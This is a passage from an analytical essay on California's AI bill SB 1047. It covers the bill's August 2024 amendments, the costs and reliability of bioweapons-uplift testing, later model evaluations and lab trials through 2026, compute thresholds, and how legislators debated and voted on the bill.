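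Critics who found the bill vague had support from the Senate committee, which had called some of the spring wording "arguably overly vague" and noted that many of the bill's definitions depended on what was reasonable. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the term "reasonable assurance" made clear only that developers did not need certainty. Wiener invited the firm to suggest clearer wording.

The August amendments, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates to August 19 and 22, answered many of these objections. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains most of them:

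| Subject | Before August | After August |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' statements | Under penalty of perjury | Signed, with existing law on false documents |
| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Main standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Retraining someone else's covered model | Duties from 3 × 10^25 operations | Duties only if it also cost more than $10 million |
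| Specific tests | Named before training | Recorded before release |
| Shutdown | Any covered model | Covered models the developer controls |
| Court orders | Named shutdown and deletion as remedies | General power to issue orders |

Andreessen Horowitz read the bill's shutdown duty more accurately than Wiener did. Wiener said the duty had never covered copies of a model outside the developer's control. The firm noticed that the bill applied that limit to modified copies but not to the original model, and the final version applied it to both.

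Reasonable care was an improvement for developers because courts have long experience with it. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stresses that nobody would have had to prove anything or prevent every harm. Under the final text, courts would have considered, among other factors, how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so a developer could have looked at its competitors to see roughly what the law required. But courts had never applied the standard to biological risks from AI, and the first developer to go to court would have had to pay to find out what it meant.

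### Open models and companies leaving the state

Legal uncertainty matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't fix or withdraw one after release. Under the final text, the developer also had to take reasonable care over copies that other people modified, unless they retrained a copy so heavily that they became its developer. Because users can remove safeguards, the developer could rely only on tests showing that the model lacked the dangerous ability, even after others had modified it.

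The R Street coalition predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out. The sponsors replied that a developer could publish any covered model after reasonably determining through tests that it had no highly hazardous capabilities. The August amendments also clarified that a developer was not responsible for an attacker who could have built a dangerous model just as easily without the developer's help.

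The reply is correct about what the law allowed, but a company may still choose not to release a model it could legally release. It earns little directly from giving a model away, so a small risk of a huge lawsuit may be enough to put it off. Most of the benefit goes to researchers, startups and other users, who have no say in the decision. Karnofsky recognized this problem, writing that some risks might justify better security for a company's private models without being serious enough to justify giving up the benefits of open release.

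Andreessen Horowitz pointed to Apple and Meta, which had recently announced that they would hold back some AI products in the European Union because of its rules. The examples show that large companies withhold products when they dislike the law. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a duty to test for biological weapons, since one of the reports the firm cited was about the EU's law on big technology companies.

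Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. Encina Advisors (2024), in an economic analysis on a CalChamber website, noted that the state had 32 of the 50 companies on a *Forbes* list of promising private AI firms. It thought other states might attract them, because those states already had industry hubs and moving there would cost less than moving overseas. Wiener answered, as he later did to Lofgren, that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz found no such condition in the text. It concluded both that the bill unlawfully burdened commerce between states and that developers could avoid it by moving. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but a developer that could avoid the bill by moving would not also have been burdened by it in another state.

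### What the tests cost

The January experiments give a rough idea of what it costs to measure uplift. RAND's 12 main teams of three had up to 80 hours per person, or 2,880 hours in all. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the participants' time would cost up to $288,000. OpenAI's 100 participants worked for up to five hours each, which would cost up to $50,000 at the same rate. A trial large enough to detect a rise in success from 5% to 15% would need about 280 people. If each worked for 80 hours, their time would cost $2.2 million, not counting the laboratory, supervisors and graders.

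SecureBio estimates that a study with enough statistical power would cost millions of dollars. A $5 million study is at most 5% of a developer's computing costs for a covered model, and a $300,000 benchmark, which is within SecureBio's range, is at most 0.3%. The delay could be a bigger burden than the expense, since a large study may take months, but a developer can run some tests while it is still finishing the model.

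The price depends on how good the model is. Karnofsky described a range of tests, from the most informative to the cheapest:

- **The ideal experiment.** Researchers would ask novices to make and release a real weapon, some with the model and some without it. Nobody can run this, for obvious reasons.
- **Laboratory substitutes.** Participants would do similarly difficult work with a harmless organism. This is slow and relatively expensive.
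- **Human advisers.** Researchers would let some participants message a human expert, to see which steps are hardest and when advice helps. They could then turn the expert's answers into automated tests for models.
- **Questions.** Researchers would test whether the model, or a person using it, can answer questions about biology or chemistry. Most tests in 2024 were of this kind.

The question tests are cheap because they are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them almost certainly can't guide someone through making a weapon, so the developer can stop testing. The developer learns much less from a good score, because a model can pass a biology exam and still be unable to help a beginner whose cell culture keeps dying. After a good score, the developer has to pay for a laboratory study or act as though the model were dangerous.

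Skeptics might still expect the tests to find warning signs. Many thought that a lack of laboratory skill, materials and equipment held attackers back, so they could expect models to know more and more biology while adding little to the risk. In that case, the cheap tests would raise false alarms about harmless models, and developers would pay for safeguards they did not need.

Karnofsky also recommended a buffer, meaning that developers act when tests suggest the dangerous ability is near. A buffer makes a developer less likely to miss a real danger, but it also causes more false alarms. How much the extra false alarms matter depends on how burdensome each one is.

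### A break-even example

An example with invented numbers shows which costs matter most. All amounts are in millions of dollars, for one model:

- Testing costs 5, and the developer always pays it.
- Safeguards cost 20, and the developer pays for them only if the tests find danger.
- The tests wrongly flag 5% of harmless models and miss 20% of dangerous ones.
- A dangerous model without safeguards causes an average loss of 500, and safeguards prevent half of it.

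The $500 million figure matches the bill's minimum for damage from a cyberattack. It could also be the expected loss from a 1-in-20 chance of a disaster that costs $10 billion.

Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous. The developer pays 5 for testing, plus 20 for safeguards if the tests flag the model, which happens with probability 0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). The average cost is therefore 6 + 15*p*. The tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time, and the safeguards then save 250, so the average benefit is 200*p*. The benefit equals the cost when *p* = 6/185, about 3%.

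If the danger never comes, *p* is zero and the duty costs 6 per model, 5 for the tests and 1 for false alarms. This supports the advocates' reply. A skeptic could consider that cost modest, and someone who saw even a 4% chance of danger would expect a net benefit.

The result changes if the law also stops some harmless releases. Suppose developers sometimes withhold a useful model because they fear a lawsuit or can't make sense of the test results, and this costs an average of $50 million per covered model. That would happen if the law stopped one release in 20 and each was worth $1 billion to the developer and its users. The average cost, in millions of dollars, rises to 56 + 15*p*, and the break-even point rises from 3% to about 30%.

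The table shows how the break-even point moves when one of the other numbers changes:

| Assumption | No lost releases | Lost releases cost 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3% | 30% |
| Testing costs 10 instead of 5 | 6% | 33% |
| Tests miss 60% of dangerous models instead of 20% | 6% | 60% |
| Tests flag 50% of harmless models instead of 5% | 8% | 34% |

Doubling the price of testing makes little difference once there are lost releases. Poor tests matter much more, because society still loses releases but gets less protection. The last row also understates the harm from false alarms, because it keeps the cost of lost releases at 50. A developer that received ten times as many false alarms would probably hold back many more harmless models.

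The argument that testing duties would do little harm if the danger never came depends mainly on how many harmless releases the law would stop and how good the tests are, and very little on the price of testing. Between April and August, the bill lost the exemption that gave developers the clearest assurance that they could safely publish a harmless model, which probably made lost releases more likely. The August amendments worked in the other direction by limiting fines and adopting a familiar legal standard. The bill's text alone does not show which effect was larger, because that would have depended on how the Attorney General and the courts used their powers.

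If the average loss from a dangerous model were 5,000 instead of 500, the break-even point would fall to about 3%, even with the lost releases. An advocate who thinks a pandemic is possible can therefore support the law while accepting that it would hold back some good models. But that argument depends on how likely and how bad the danger is, and the third reply was supposed to persuade people who disagreed about that.

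Better tests would help both sides. *Thoughts on SB-1047* argues, in discussing the spring exemption, that the more easily testers can rule out dangerous abilities, the more precisely a law can target the models that have them. In 2024, testers could often clear a weak model cheaply, but they had no agreed way to clear a model that knew a lot of biology.

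## Did later models bear out the forecast?

In August 2024, Bengio and his co-signers wrote that the case for the bill would become clearer within a year. Nine months later, in May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people make biological weapons. It released the model with stricter safeguards than it had used on any earlier one.

Advocates expected tests of stronger models to reveal warning signs, the models' help to become measurable, and attacks to become more likely. By the end of 2026, the warning signs had appeared. Researchers had measured clear gains on written plans and biology questions, but not in laboratory work by beginners, and nobody had measured the chance of an attack.

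### The first model Anthropic could not clear

Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic had pledged in 2023 not to release certain models until it had safety measures that could contain them. Its stricter level, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had adopted an if-then commitment like the ones Karnofsky described, without a law requiring it.

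The most direct evidence came from a trial that Anthropic reported in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans. Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model), and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic put the uplift from Opus 4 at 2.53 times.

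Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The Opus 4 group scored 63%, give or take 13 points, and would have needed 70% to reach 2.8 times the control score. The result was therefore on the acceptable side, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that threshold to rule out danger.

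No model could have reached the upper threshold, because the control group scored 25% and the maximum score of 100% is only four times that. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw gain of 0.8, was also out of reach if it meant a gap of 80 percentage points. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not show the amount of uplift that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

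The 13-point margins could be standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard deviations, the gap between the two groups is about six standard errors, and chance is a poor explanation for it. If they are standard errors, the gap is only about two standard errors, which is borderline in groups this small. Every participant also made mistakes that the graders counted as critical failures.

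Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4 pointed in different directions:

- **Agents working alone.** The model had to complete two long virology tasks on a computer, including the design of laboratory protocols. Anthropic treated a score under 50% as reassuring and one over 80% as a sign of ASL-3 ability. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.
- **Knowledge.** On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat human experts on 17. The line for concern was 27, and an earlier Claude model had managed 18.
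- **Experts' opinions.** Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model over three days. They thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.
- **Evading controls on DNA orders.** The model could design DNA that would assemble correctly, or DNA that got past suppliers' screening, but not DNA that did both.

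Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic calling its decision "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science training who tried to make such weapons. That uncertainty reflects the limits of the company's tests as well as the abilities of its model. Epoch AI found that AI systems had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology knowledge, after mostly scoring below human experts in early 2023. A developer can no longer use such tests to clear a new model, even if the model is no more useful to an attacker than earlier ones.

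OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks with little direction. It treated the product as having "high" capability in biology and chemistry under its safety policy, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table covering seven AI companies, lists a trial only for Anthropic. It omits OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4, by then a much older model. OpenAI's decision therefore probably rested on other kinds of tests rather than on a measured gain in what people could do with the product.

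Two leading developers had found something worrying within a year of the professors' letter. This supports the prediction that testing would find warning signs, but that was the easiest part of the forecast to meet. Both companies acted because they could not rule out danger, so their decisions don't show how great the danger was.

Anthropic's later experience also gives some support to skeptics who expected false alarms. In August 2026 it changed its safeguards so that Claude Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It kept the blocks on work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had evidently decided that it could safely answer most of the requests it had been blocking.

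### Help on paper

Comparing people with and without a model is the better check on whether uplift had become measurable. Anthropic's planning trial is one of the few in which a developer applied the same marking scheme to several models. Under the updated scheme, uplift was 1.53 times with Claude Sonnet 3.7 (released in February 2025), 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Opus 4.

RAND and OpenAI could not have shown such a trend in 2024, because each tested models from a single generation. The trend is only rough evidence, since the Sonnet 3.7 figure came from an earlier round of testing and the Sonnet 4 group used a preliminary version that was probably weaker. The trial also can't show how much had changed since RAND's null result, because RAND's teams used models with their safeguards on and spent up to seven weeks on their plans.

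Another experiment, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), measured knowledge by having people without biology expertise answer difficult biology questions and do computer-based tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. The paper reports that those with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them.

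On one of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7% and those without scored 5.1%. Human virologists average 22.1%, so the models more than made up for the novices' lack of training, at least on test questions. The confidence interval is far from 1, so chance is not a plausible explanation, and uplift in answering biology questions had become measurable.

### The laboratory trial

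Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, tested hands-on laboratory work in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues had 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, work in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Using a harmless virus, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. Participants were taught only safety techniques. Staff gave them goals, but they had to find the methods themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

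The timing suits the professors' forecast unusually well. Opus 4 was available from the start, and participants got GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, a year to the day after the date of the letter. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks. The table sets the results beside the predictions of a panel of biology experts and experienced forecasters:

| | Internet only | With models |
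|---|---|---|
| Panel's prediction, three core tasks | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result, three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Result, growing cells only | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Result, growing cells only, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

On the main outcome, the group with models did slightly worse than the internet-only group (p = 0.76). Its success rate was 0.79 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial had low power and could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, but based on the counts of successes, the true change in the success rate probably lies between a fall of about 10 percentage points and a rise of about 7. That is evidence against the 10-point rise that GovAI used in its estimate of bioterrorism risk, at least for beginners with eight weeks and the models of mid-2025.

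A smaller gain could still matter. A model that raised the success rate from 3% to 6% would double the number of people who could do the work, and this trial would probably not have detected the increase.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. They also did better at the task overall, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) and reached it only among those who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). The second comparison leaves out people who dropped out, so it is weaker evidence of how access to a model affects everyone who gets it.

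The participants with AI access were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people did all the steps in sequence, so a group that pulled ahead early would tend to stay ahead. Marcus's comparison of OpenAI's five tasks to coin flips has the same problem, since coin flips are independent.

When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis, they estimated that AI models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some real benefit at about 86%. They label this analysis post hoc because they added it after seeing how few people had finished. The interval's upper limit is just above the 2.53 times that Anthropic found for planning, so the trial makes an equally large gain in the laboratory look unlikely but can't rule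 it out.

The records of what participants did help explain the gap between the two kinds of work. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on a DNA assembly task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without them became surer that models would have helped.

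The work in the trial was easier than it would be for a terrorist, because participants were given the laboratory, equipment and materials and did the steps separately instead of as one project. But the participants were students with little practice at getting good answers from a model, and a more skilled user might have learned more. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

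### Does hands-on skill still protect people?

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND at the end of 2025, is much more pessimistic. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments put too much trust in tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily write down. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the difficult chemistry needed to make a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

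These evaluations measured the quality of the models' advice, but nobody followed that advice in a laboratory. One bomber's success doesn't show how many others would have failed. Hong and colleagues tested stronger models with many people and found little evidence that such advice enables beginners to complete the work.

Their trial does support one of Brent and McKelvey's points. Specialists had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Tacit knowledge may therefore be a weaker barrier than many skeptics assumed. If so, it was already weak without AI, so its weakness does not add to the model's marginal risk.

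Brent and McKelvey's claim that models can already guide "motivated users" may also be about people unlike the students in Active Site's trial. A trained biologist can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. No laboratory trial of trained biologists seems to have been published by mid-2026. This is a serious gap, because experts are probably the first group that a model could bring to a dangerous level.

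The evidence on experts comes from written work. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of virology protocols, biologists with PhDs who had help from a model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. According to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants using that model made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. No group produced a complete protocol. The newer Opus model did worse than the older one, but results from small groups can vary for reasons other than the model.

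Agents working alone improved too. Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the human experts' average, and scored above 80% on both of Anthropic's long virology tasks. It nearly matched leading specialists on a task that involved predicting what a genetic sequence does. These tasks were all done on a computer, and the results don't show that an agent could get a virus made.

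### Did attacks become more likely?

Anthropic's language about its models grew stronger during 2026. In June, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". By September, it had gone beyond saying what it could not rule out. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon (CB-1). It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon (CB-2).

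That statement is more worrying than the one about Opus 4, but it is still a judgment based mostly on work done on paper or on a screen. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the CB-2 decision depended heavily on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. A group that small can describe a model's weaknesses well but can't reliably estimate how often an attacker would succeed.

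The November 2026 model, Mythos 5.2, improved substantially in tests but did not produce a workable plan. Teams of specialists had 16 hours to work on a difficult scenario with the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that reproducing their reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model.

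But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how new its ideas were. The 15 days are the graders' estimate, because no team did the same work without the model. The participants' opinions also deserve some caution, because the two groups in Active Site's trial came to hold such different views of how useful the models were.

Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote the guide to SB 1047 as thezvi, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2. He was not convinced that such tests would give advance warning of a model that did, and he wanted Anthropic to say what score would have counted as reaching it. OpenAI had the same problem in January 2024.

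A model that can help an attacker raises the risk only if an attacker can get that help. Anthropic tested versions without safeguards, but the public gets a protected one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. How much this lowers the risk depends on how well the safeguards and vetting work, which the uplift trials did not measure. These measures do not protect against an open-weight model with similar abilities. One of the three models that Brent and McKelvey questioned, Llama 3.1 405B, was open-weight.

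Counting attacks would not show for a long time whether the forecast was right. Mouton and colleagues' figure of 36 biological attacks in 50 years is an average of about 1.4 every two years. If AI had doubled the rate in 2025, the average would be about 2.9. The chance of seeing exactly two attacks in two years would be 25% at the old rate and 23% at the doubled rate. The prediction that attacks would become more likely may be true, and the stronger results in system cards make it more plausible than it was in 2024, but no result from 2025 or 2026 confirms it.

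### Would SB 1047 have covered these models?

The advocates had expected the danger to appear in models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Several of the models that gave measurable uplift were probably below that threshold. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a correction that Willison (2025) reposted. Sonnet 3.7 would have met neither the compute condition nor the cost condition in SB 1047. Anthropic has not published a compute figure for Opus 4, so nobody outside the company can be sure whether it exceeded the threshold.

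Much more became public on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published data on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used considerably less. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online forum thread about the disclosure.

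"Most" leaves room for exceptions, most likely Mythos and Fable. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the thread, noted that the statement is consistent with those models having used more. In the spring, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had guessed that the first Mythos model took about 10^27 operations, a figure that *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes as speculation. If he was right, the threshold would have covered the Claude models that caused the most concern about weapons, as Wiener intended. But if Opus 4 was below the threshold, the first model covered would have come almost a year after Anthropic found a model it could not clear.

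Better training methods explain much of this, as critics of the compute threshold had warned in 2024. Nesov guessed that methods introduced during 2026 made each operation about three times as useful. If so, a developer could match a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations using only 10^26, and the bill would no longer have applied. The state could not have lowered the threshold before 2027.

Anthropic also changed its position. It had supported SB 53, California's later law, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in the report that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do. He expected the lower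 threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

Anthropic tested its smaller models anyway, under its own policy. SB 1047 would not have stopped a developer without such a policy from releasing an equally capable model below the bill's threshold without testing it. The spring version of the bill might have, through a clause on benchmark scores that the Legislature had dropped by June 2024.

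## Which of these arguments did lawmakers accept?

Lawmakers decided on SB 1047 in 2024, months before any developer reported a model that it could not clear of bioweapons risk. Their committee analyses, hearing transcripts and votes show which arguments they repeated in public, but not what they privately believed. Most of them accepted that the state should act before a disaster, and so did Newsom when he vetoed the bill. The argument that a null result does not show safety barely came up, because neither side talked much about the January experiments.

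### What committee staff told members

Before a California committee votes on a bill, its staff write an analysis for the members. In their analysis for the April 2024 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff accepted the argument for acting early. They described several open letters about the dangers of AI and wrote that "the need to respond to these potential harms now is evident". They supported this with Scharre's warning that regulation would come too late if lawmakers waited for concrete harm.

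In June, the staff of the Assembly privacy committee gave their members the same warning. They credited that part of their analysis to the Senate committee and copied most of it, including the sentence that introduces the warning, so the two warnings are not independent.

The parts that the Assembly staff wrote themselves are better evidence of what they thought. The staff described the bill as dealing with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They also wrote that it was "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. So they agreed with opponents about the models of the day and supported the bill anyway. Wiener had taken the same position in April. On that view, a null result for GPT-4 is not an argument against the law, because the law is meant for more advanced models.

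The Assembly staff also allowed for the forecast being wrong. Their amendments would have required the officials who updated the compute threshold from 2027 to follow the scientific literature and to consider how much computation had gone into any models that turned out to be reasonably likely to cause critical harm. Lawmakers would have acted on a forecast and let officials correct it with later evidence, which is a reasonable answer to people who wanted the evidence first. However, the officials could have changed the threshold but could not have ended the duties.

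The evidence for the forecast was mostly expert opinion. When the Chamber of Progress complained that the bill's scenarios had "no basis in reality", the Senate staff replied that this contradicted what industry leaders and leading academics had said publicly. They cited the one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The staff also quoted Hinton's and Bengio's endorsements of the bill.

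That reply shows that well-informed people were worried, which was enough to answer a claim that the worry was imaginary, but it does not show that any model had helped anyone do anything dangerous. Neither analysis mentions RAND's experiment or OpenAI's, so a legislator who relied on them would not have learned that anyone had tried to measure uplift or that the results were null.

The closest thing to the argument about null results was a quotation in the letter of support from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The quotation came from METR, whose researchers had tested early versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR thought developers now had to check carefully whether systems more capable than Claude and GPT-4 could cause catastrophic harm, because "it's no longer obvious that they won't be able to." METR was claiming only that testers could no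 longer rule out danger in the next generation. The Senate staff printed the quotation among the supporters' arguments and did not discuss it.

The Assembly staff were much more interested in the argument that testing costs little. They accepted it, calling basic risk assessments "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" from an industry that claims to have their interests at heart. But in the same document they proposed abolishing the exemption for models that passed their tests, an exemption that had made the bill's duties cheapest for harmless models.

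### What members asked at the hearings

CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization, published transcripts of the hearings on April 2 (*Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024) and July 2 (*Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). At both hearings, each side could call two main witnesses, who had about two minutes each, which left little time for statistics.

Nobody at either hearing mentioned the January experiments. No member asked how much help a chatbot could give someone who wanted to make a biological weapon. Wiener brought Chris Painter, METR's policy director, to both hearings to answer technical questions about testing, but no member asked him any.

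In April, Wiener told the senators that the bill "only regulates systems that don't even exist yet today." None of them treated this as a reason to wait. Their doubts were mostly about whether California could do the job:

- **Dave Min**, a Democrat with a background in banking, compared the bill to bank regulation. He thought federal regulators were better paid and more expert than the state's, and he worried that companies might use compliance with a weak California law as an argument against stronger federal rules. He still voted yes, saying that AI would have made great leaps by the following year and that lawmakers were "racing against the clock".
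- **Roger Niello**, a Republican, brought up the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and said that the danger it stood for was real. His objection was that a California law could not prevent the harm if other states and countries did nothing. He declined to support the bill or oppose it.
- **Aisha Wahab**, a Democrat who had worked in technology, said that policy was far behind technology on many fronts and that the bill was a starting point.
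- **Thomas Umberg**, the committee's Democratic chair, asked about legal terms, deadlines and who would pay if several companies shared the blame. He also worried that the compute threshold would soon be out of date, and suggested letting a state body change it.

Min and Wahab accepted the core of Scharre's argument, that AI advances faster than lawmakers act. Niello questioned how far a state law could reach, but he did not ask for better evidence that the danger existed.

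The industry's witnesses did not emphasize the lack of evidence either. CalChamber's witness called the requirements vague and possibly infeasible. The Chamber of Progress's witness even said the bill raised "legitimate concerns", although the group's letter had dismissed the bill's scenarios as fiction. Opponents may have thought that practical objections would work better on legislators than pointing to the lack of evidence. If so, the advocates never had to defend their view of null results before the legislators who were voting, and the hearings cannot show whether it would have persuaded them.

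The exception came in July, when Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and founder of several companies, told the Assembly committee that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks" with hypothetical tests. He wanted the state to fund research into how models work and to develop credible tests. Public pressure would then lead developers to use the tests, and if it didn't, lawmakers could require them. He compared the AI industry to the car industry in 1900, when nobody regulated it.

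Damon Connolly, a Democrat, replied, "do we wait for a catastrophe before regulating for safety?" Wiener added that a huge number of people had died before the government regulated cars in the 1960s.

The comparison with cars supports each side on a different point. Car accidents are frequent, so by the 1960s regulators could learn from decades of crashes which designs killed people. Nobody has such data on AI and mass-casualty attacks, which supports Stoica's view that research has to come first. But a country can learn from car crashes because each one kills only a few people. If the first accident might kill thousands, learning from accidents is a terrible plan, which supports Wiener. Connolly's question also left out what Stoica had proposed. The state could have paid for better tests immediately, without passing the bill or waiting for a disaster.

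Supporters relied more on a comparison with social media. Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, told the senators in April that society had already failed to rein in social media, and Gandhi and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made similar points in July. Legislators knew this example well. It supports the claim that rules are harder to write once an industry is large and its products are widely used, but it isn't evidence of how likely a biological attack is.

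Supporters also repeatedly told members that the companies had already promised to do the tests. Ash Kalra, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly committee, made the same point when opponents complained about the risk to developers. Connolly welcomed the promises but worried that the public had to rely on them. He saw them as evidence that a law was feasible and also as a reason to want one.

Joe Patterson, a Republican, accepted the cost argument only as far as testing. He agreed that developers should test their models and did not object to paying for the tests, but he thought the penalties might be too heavy for something the state was not yet testing at all. "Let's test these models, let's get some reporting back," he suggested. Wiener had called the bill "light touch", but Patterson said nobody else, for or against it, had described it to him that way. He worried about what would happen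 to developers after the tests, as Andreessen Horowitz did a month later.

### What the votes can show

The bill passed every vote it faced. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) lists the tallies up to July, and Senator Wiener's office gave the final Senate count in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. These were the main votes:

| Date in 2024 | Body | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
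| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Full Senate, on the amended bill | 29 | 9 |

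The votes on SB 1047 do not show which arguments lawmakers accepted. The bill also included whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, which even the Chamber of Progress praised. A legislator could have voted for it because of either provision, party loyalty or respect for Wiener, without having any view on biological weapons.

The early votes are especially weak evidence of which arguments lawmakers accepted. Umberg called the first hearing one step in "a very long journey" and expected the bill to pass his committee with many questions still open. Min voted yes while warning that the state might be taking on more than it could do well. For both, a yes vote meant roughly that the bill deserved more work. The 9–0 tally also does not reflect Niello's doubts, since two of the committee's 11 members did not vote and he was presumably one of them.

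The two votes of the full Senate are more informative because the same body voted twice. Opposition grew from one senator in May to nine in August, even though Wiener had softened the bill in between. If senators had cared only about the text, opposition should have fallen. But by August, investors, OpenAI and members of Congress were also campaigning against the bill. The timing suggests that the campaign had some effect, but it cannot show whether senators found the opponents' reasons convincing or were responding to how many powerful people opposed the bill.

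Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The Senate had enough, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short. Wiener had told the Assembly committee in July that the Legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century, so the governor's opinion was the one that counted.

### Why California's members of Congress disagreed

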